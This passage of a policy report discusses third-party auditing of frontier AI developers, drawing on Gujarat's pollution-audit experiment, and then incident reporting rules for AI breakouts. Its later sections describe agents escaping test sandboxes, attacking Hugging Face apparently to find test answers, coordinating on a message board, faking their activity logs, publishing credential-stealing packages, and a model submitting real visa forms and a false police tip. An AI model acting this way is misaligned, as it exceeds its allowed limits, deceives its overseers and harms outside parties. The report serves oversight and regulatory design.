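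Kunreuther, McNulty and Kang (2002) argued in *Third‐Party Inspection as an Alternative to Command and Control Regulation* for combining such inspections with insurance. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident wants an accurate report of problems such as a corroded tank. That reasoning is weaker for catastrophes, because insurers limit what they will pay. If a policy covers $500 million and a disaster costs $20 billion, the insurer bears 2.5% of the loss.

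The trial involved far too few audits to show an effect on accidents. The EPA returned to the idea years later, when it amended its accident rule. According to the consultancy Primatech, the agency was worried that some facilities kept having accidents and hadn't found the right precautions through their own audits. The amendments set standards of competence and independence for outside auditors, and required facilities to justify rejecting any of the auditors' recommendations.

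### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on outside auditors comes from Gujarat, which since 1996 has required factories with high pollution potential to hire auditors. The auditors measure pollution at each plant three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to find out whether the reports were accurate and how to improve their accuracy.

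The system's rules already included sensible safeguards. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for filing a false report. But each plant chose its auditor and paid for the audit. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

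The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
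- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

In the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just within it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

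The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), mostly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, which Duflo and colleagues connect with the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also made the estimated fall larger. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

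The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that each part needs the others. If a regulator only repeats some readings, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency when they look for their next client. If it only assigns auditors, a low fee may still not cover the measurements. If it only raises the fee, auditors can keep the extra money and change nothing. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, because the pollution they reported under the new system jumped when the bonuses began. Gujarat adopted random assignment in its own guidelines in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network behind the study.

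For AI, this evidence applies most directly to tests of models. An auditor in Gujarat measured a physical quantity against a legal limit, and a second engineer could measure it again days later. A second evaluator can likewise repeat a model test, but if a second reviewer disagrees with the first about whether a framework is adequate, that does not show that the first made an error.

The plants also had a strong reason to care about the auditors' reports, because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. Illinois's fines are too small to give a developer a strong reason to adopt an expensive safeguard, even if honest audits exposed every breach.

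### What makes auditors report more

Multinational companies hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, which found an average of 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did. They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the same supplier before, even after adjusting for the number of earlier audits.

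Training in auditing also made a difference. Teams reported one more violation, on average, for every seven additional courses their best-trained member had taken. Postgraduate degrees had no clear effect. If the same is true in AI, a doctorate in machine learning won't by itself make someone a good auditor, and a course like Massachusetts's 48-hour one could be worthwhile.

Who pays had a much smaller effect in the supply-chain study than the whole package had in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, since the supply-chain study counted reported violations and had no second inspection to compare them with. But in its data the buyer nearly always decided who would pay, so a supplier that paid for an audit hadn't necessarily chosen the auditor, and that choice may matter more than who pays.

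Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, reviewed the wider research and found two more causes of leniency. Auditors go easier on a firm when they hope to sell it other services and when they face more competition. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) describes the supply-chain research and concludes that regimes should rotate auditors and stop audited firms from paying them.

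Independence is only one of the things that make an auditor effective. *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* (Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, 2020) found that a clothing brand's own auditors did better than independent ones when they inspected its business partners' factories. The brand's staff were still independent of the factories, and they worked for the party that wanted the information. In AI regulation, that party is the government, so the closest equivalent is a government examiner.

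### What the AI rules require

Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares this requirement to a similar one for online content in the EU's Digital Services Act.

The Illinois act requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can use the same one indefinitely, and the state doesn't license auditors. The act has no rule on whether selling the developer other services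 counts as a financial interest.

The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. The report must describe and explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. It must also list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report, but risks less by signing carelessly than a Massachusetts planner does, because the auditor has no state licence to lose.

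Because this is an audit of compliance, a developer that kept to a reckless threshold would pass.

The developer must let the auditor see the unredacted framework and anything else the audit reasonably requires. It can require the auditor to work on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The act protects unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, but doesn't require the developer to give the state one.

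California and New York dropped an audit duty while drafting their laws. They require developers only to disclose how far outside assessors took part, so a developer that used none could say so and comply. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the same disclosure among the duties in Illinois, which also requires an audit.

The EU code's requirements for outside review mainly concern testing. Companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. They also don't need them if they search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and find nobody suitable, but they must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators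 must have expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and adequate security.

The exception for a failed search makes sense because few evaluators exist. But it could also give a company a reason to set terms that no good evaluator would accept, so the AI Office should read the public call before allowing the exception.

### Licensed verifiers and resident evaluators

Some legislators want the government to license the reviewers. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Large developers would have to hire one for their audits. Virginia has passed a law, SB 384, requiring state officials to study whether such a system would work.

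Officials could refuse a licence to a firm that lacked the expertise, and a licensed auditor would risk losing its licence for bad work. But Gujarat also certified its auditors and could strike them off, and nearly three in ten of the readings checked under the old system were still falsely reported as compliant. The threat does little to deter false reporting unless the regulator checks some of the auditor's work. Under the draft law, developers would still hire the verifiers, and if they could choose freely among them, verifiers would have a reason to compete by being lenient.

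Another proposal would put evaluators inside the laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 outline of legislation that also called for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. An evaluator working inside a laboratory could see how staff use an unreleased model, while an annual auditor would mostly have to reconstruct this from records. Several disputes about compliance have depended on internal facts of this kind.

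The supply-chain research is a reason for caution, because a resident has a closer and longer relationship with the company than any visiting auditor. Someone who eats lunch with the safety team every day may find it awkward to accuse them of breaking the law. Short rotations and a government salary would help. Many meat plants had significant violations despite their daily inspectors, so presence alone doesn't guarantee good plans either.

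### Too few reviewers and too few clients

Auditors would come from the same small pool of experts as the developers' own staff. An auditor who hopes to join a developer in two years has a reason to be lenient with it now. Illinois's ban on financial interests doesn't clearly cover the prospect of a future job, though the audit report has to disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved. A waiting period before an auditor could take a job with a client would reduce the problem, but it might discourage good people from becoming auditors.

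AI auditors would depend heavily on each client. An auditor with two equal clients would lose half its work if one left. In Gujarat, a team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a team with a full load would lose only about 7% of its work if one plant left. Gujarat's auditors still misreported, because a reputation for leniency helped them win work from other plants, so giving AI auditors more clients wouldn't prevent misreporting by itself.

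Competition tends to make auditors lenient, so a small market has one advantage. If only three firms can do the job, a developer frustrated with one has few others to try. But the three could also charge a great deal, and a developer might object that they all miss the same problems.

Confidentiality makes auditors' mistakes harder to find. If an auditor can't take notes away, the state can't easily reconstruct how the auditor reached a conclusion. Similarly, readers couldn't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its investigation at Anthropic. Illinois could require the developer to keep the auditor's working papers in a sealed archive on its premises, where a second auditor with clearance could later repeat part of the work. The developer already has to keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

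The hardest problem is the lack of a standard. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but according to the blog anintent, the technology trade group NetChoice objected that AI safety has neither recognised audit standards nor certified auditors. That objection is stronger against certifying that a framework is adequate than against checking that a developer ran the tests it promised. An auditor needs little more than the framework and the test records to check that.

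Without a standard, though, vague commitments can easily pass an audit. Illinois could require each audit report to list the commitments in the framework that were too vague to check. The auditor wouldn't have to decide what a good safeguard is, and a developer with 30 uncheckable commitments would look worse than one with three. A duty to follow the plan gives developers a reason to write vague commitments, and the list would weaken that incentive.

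### Which of Gujarat's safeguards would work for AI

| Safeguard in Gujarat | Does Illinois require it? | Is it practicable with about eight developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No, the developer chooses | Yes, from a short approved list |
| Payment from a central fund | No, the developer pays | Yes |
| Repeating a random sample of the work | No | Yes, if it happens within every audit |
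| Higher pay for accuracy | No | Only for results that someone can measure again |

A central fund would be the easiest to set up. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running its law. If each annual audit cost $2 million, eight developers would together pay $16 million a year into the fund, and the state would pay the auditors. A developer could no longer threaten to withhold the fee or offer a larger contract next year in return for a favorable report.

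Random assignment would need exceptions for auditors who have a conflict of interest or lack the right expertise. With four approved auditors, one might have recently advised the developer and another might lack expertise in biology, leaving two to draw from. Even a draw between two would stop the developer from choosing the more lenient one. An auditor will probably spend much of the first year learning how the company works, so the state could make a new draw only every three years and require the old auditor to brief the new one.

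Gujarat's 20% sample doesn't suit such a small industry. If the state rechecked each developer's annual audit with a 20% probability, a developer would have about a one-in-three chance of going five years without a recheck. The state should instead repeat a small part of every audit. If an auditor got 20 out of 100 checks wrong, a second team that repeated 10 of the checks at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. The second team should come from an organization that never sells audits to developers, such as a government testing body or a university. For its rechecks, Gujarat used engineering colleges that never audited the plants in the study.

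Paying auditors for accuracy works only where the second team can produce a comparable answer, for example by rerunning a model test or checking the date a manager approved a release. The second team can't verify the first auditor's judgment that a safety team had enough authority. If bonuses depended only on repeatable checks, auditors might spend less time on such judgments. The state would therefore do better to keep the bonus small and use the repeat checks mainly to decide which auditors stay on its list.

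## Incident reports as a substitute for measuring rare harms

An audit can show whether a developer follows its framework, but not whether following it makes a catastrophe less likely. Counting catastrophes won't show that either. Suppose a frontier AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The chance of ten years without one is then about 90%, or about 95% if a law halves the yearly risk. Someone who initially thinks the law is equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should, after ten years without a catastrophe, be only about 51% confident that it works. To become 75% confident, they would need roughly 220 years without one.

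Researchers who studied the toxic chemical laws had yearly release figures from thousands of factories. The harms the AI laws are meant to prevent are rare, so anyone evaluating those laws will have to count less serious incidents, as Norway's offshore regulator did with gas leaks.

### Near misses and leading indicators

A near miss is an event that could have led to an accident but didn't, such as a gas leak that doesn't ignite. A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before the accident rate does. The number of near misses can be a leading indicator, as can the time a company takes to notice that an AI agent has left its test environment.

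Less serious incidents are useful evidence because they happen more often. Suppose agents break out of test environments 40 times a year across the industry, and a law cuts that to 20. If the law had no effect, the chance of 20 or fewer breakouts in a year would be below one in a thousand, so a single year of data could be informative. This assumes that breakouts happen independently, but one badly built test environment might cause a dozen. Treating a lower count as lower risk also assumes that each breakout stays equally dangerous. If breakouts fell by half but each became three times as likely to end in catastrophe, the overall risk would rise by 50%.

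In October 2026, three US federal agencies defined a near miss for AI in voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

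In one of Hoefer's examples, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The episode did little harm, but it showed that a model would leave its test environment to finish a task.

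### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. Agents built on the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

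Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its own models were responsible, according to a letter to the company from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part in it five days later. OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office.

On 3 August, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop tests of this kind until it had shown that it could run them safely. A week later, Governor Newsom set up a programme to defend the state's infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program*, 2026). On the same day, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack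 "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The state's attorney general investigated anyway and sued OpenAI in November under other laws.

According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the EU's AI Office judged the documents OpenAI had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had reportedly gained access to three outside organisations.

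OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, conduct a limited investigation. Their review covered 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, weeks before that period began. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. An evaluator of SB 53 therefore can't use their findings to determine whether OpenAI's framework covered the test or whether staff followed it.

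### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same definition.

| Kind of incident | What makes it reportable | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies model weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Actual harm from that risk | No |
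| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Unclear |

The first three kinds of incident require harm to have happened. The fourth doesn't, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026) read the exclusion more narrowly in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. On their reading, it arguably doesn't apply because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception.

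The evidence of deception has become stronger since July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside review later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

A developer could argue that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage doesn't demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can settle that question without the facts an incident report should supply. SB 53 leaves the first judgment to the developer, which has a reason to decide that the risk hasn't increased.

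*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. California's first annual summary of these incidents, due in January 2027, could therefore contain none, even though the governor's office refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments. A count of zero would be a misleading measure of safety.

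The state wouldn't learn much from a qualifying report either. The developer has to include only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

### Whether EU law required a report

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

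Legislators wrote that definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses, and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. Maarten Herbosch explains the consequences in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Of the harms the definition covers, only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI didn't have to report the attack.

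The European Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines and the code of practice both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines mention a model copying itself out of a secure environment, which suggests that a breach can be caused by the model as well as aimed at it. Herbosch finds this reading persuasive because the duty is meant to keep regulators informed. But the guidelines don't bind courts or companies.

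The Act may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI didn't intend to release the model mainly responsible for the attack. The Act probably covered the incident because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. A future attack might involve only unreleased models.

OpenAI's conduct shows how much reporting depends on a company's own reading of its duty. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on that incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A count of formal reports would therefore include the Hugging Face attack but miss the RubyGems one.

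### California's attempt to widen the definition

Newsom responded to the breakouts on 18 September with Executive Order N-9-26. It gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order also revived SB 1047's idea of a shutdown capability.

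The agencies' report recommends expanded incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

None of this has changed the reporting duty yet. On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he would issue another order the following week to speed up preparations (Wolffe 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The next governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide on the bills, and he has promised "full incident reporting".

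### What a good indicator needs

A useful indicator needs an observable trigger. In its recommendations for the executive order, LawAI proposes that developers report any unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, any model that circumvents its developer's controls, any autonomous cyberattack by a model, and any damage to critical infrastructure. Developers would report these whether or not anyone was hurt. Companies could still disagree about what counts as circumventing a control, but much less than they could about whether catastrophic risk has materially increased.

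LawAI would apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. Public information doesn't show whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was above SB 53's computing threshold, so the current duty may not have applied to that model.

Reporting deadlines achieve little without a duty to detect incidents. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that took two months to notice a reportable incident could still report it on time, and one that never noticed would never have to report it. LawAI therefore recommends requiring reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI has asked California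 for a similar duty to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing.

Companies also need some assurance that a candid report won't be used against them. Hoefer points out that a report on what failed and what engineers knew would help other developers prevent similar incidents, but could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. Aviation has a "safe harbor" that exempts people who report incidents from some penalties. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends trying one for AI. The EU code offers partial protection by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

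A full safe harbor could let a reckless developer escape punishment by reporting promptly. A narrower rule would stop prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but let them use the underlying logs and emails. The protection should lapse if the company reports late or leaves out something important.

Finally, someone needs the power to investigate incidents. LawAI would let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish its findings. It would also require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years. GovAI would require independent investigations only for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it. These would have helped Hugging Face, because days passed before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

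### The case against counting everything

California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. This reflects a sensible worry that officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss the important one, and that writing reports takes engineers away from containing the incident.

The burden depends on how much a report has to contain. If eight developers each sent 1,000 short notices a year and an official spent half an hour on each, reading them would take about two full-time staff, but investigating them all would be impossible. Arnold and Llerena suggest broad categories for brief reports and narrow ones for demanding reports. When speed matters, a company could send a simple notice first and the details once it has contained the problem.

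Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the breakouts to faulty test environments that long-established security standards could have prevented, rather than to models outsmarting the people containing them. If he is right, a fall in breakouts might mean that companies had fixed their networks, while the models remained just as willing to misbehave. That would still be an improvement, but reports need to distinguish better security from better-behaved models.

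At worst, incident counts can make a careful company look more dangerous than a careless one. Suppose one developer has 40 breakouts and detects 30, while another has 100 and detects 10. The second appears three times as safe, although it had two and a half times as many breakouts. A law that improves detection will also make the industry's figures worse at first. Closer searching may already have had this effect without a new law. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Someone comparing early and late 2026 would see a surge in reports but couldn't tell how much of it came from searching harder.

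Regulators can partly correct for this by measuring how many breakouts each developer detects. A government team could secretly stage 20 harmless breakouts at each developer. If the developer's monitors caught 15 of them and also found 30 real ones, the total number of real breakouts would be about 40, assuming the staged ones were as easy to spot as the real ones. Publishing the detection rate alongside the number of real breakouts found would give a company credit for looking for them.

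### What to collect for an evaluation in five years

An evaluator in late 2031 will need more than a yearly total, and much of the information they need will be lost unless developers start recording it now.

| Data to collect | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses, sorted by severity and cause | Whether the dangerous kinds are becoming rarer |
| Hours of agent activity, and the number of high-risk tests | Whether a change in the count reflects a change in use |
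| When each incident began, when someone detected it, and when the company reported it | Whether detection and reporting are getting faster |
| Who detected it | Whether companies find their own failures before victims do |
| Results of staged breakouts | How many real incidents the reports miss |
| What the framework required, and whether staff did it | Whether the plan was inadequate or the company ignored it |
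| What the company changed afterwards | Whether the same failure happens again |

The second row matters because developers are running far more agents. If breakouts doubled while agent activity grew tenfold, the rate per hour of agent activity would have fallen by 80%, but the public would still face twice as many breakouts. An evaluator should therefore report both the number of breakouts and the rate.

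The row on frameworks relates most directly to the laws. If most serious incidents happened where a developer had broken its own framework, stronger enforcement would be the obvious remedy. But if developers had mostly followed their frameworks, the frameworks would be inadequate, and larger fines for breaking them would do little to prevent incidents.

If states began collecting broader incident data in 2027, they would have a year of figures from before Illinois's first audits to compare with later ones. An improvement wouldn't prove that the audits caused it, because there are so few companies and no similar group outside the laws. But investigators could check whether auditors had found the weaknesses that companies then fixed.

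Data from frontier developers will also miss incidents involving agents that other people build on freely downloadable models, which Matias and Zhang consider an urgent gap. Any change in the definition of an incident will also make counts from before and after the change hard to compare. If California widens its definition in 2027 and again in 2029, officials should keep publishing a count under the earlier definition as well, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether a higher count reflects a more dangerous year or the wider definition.
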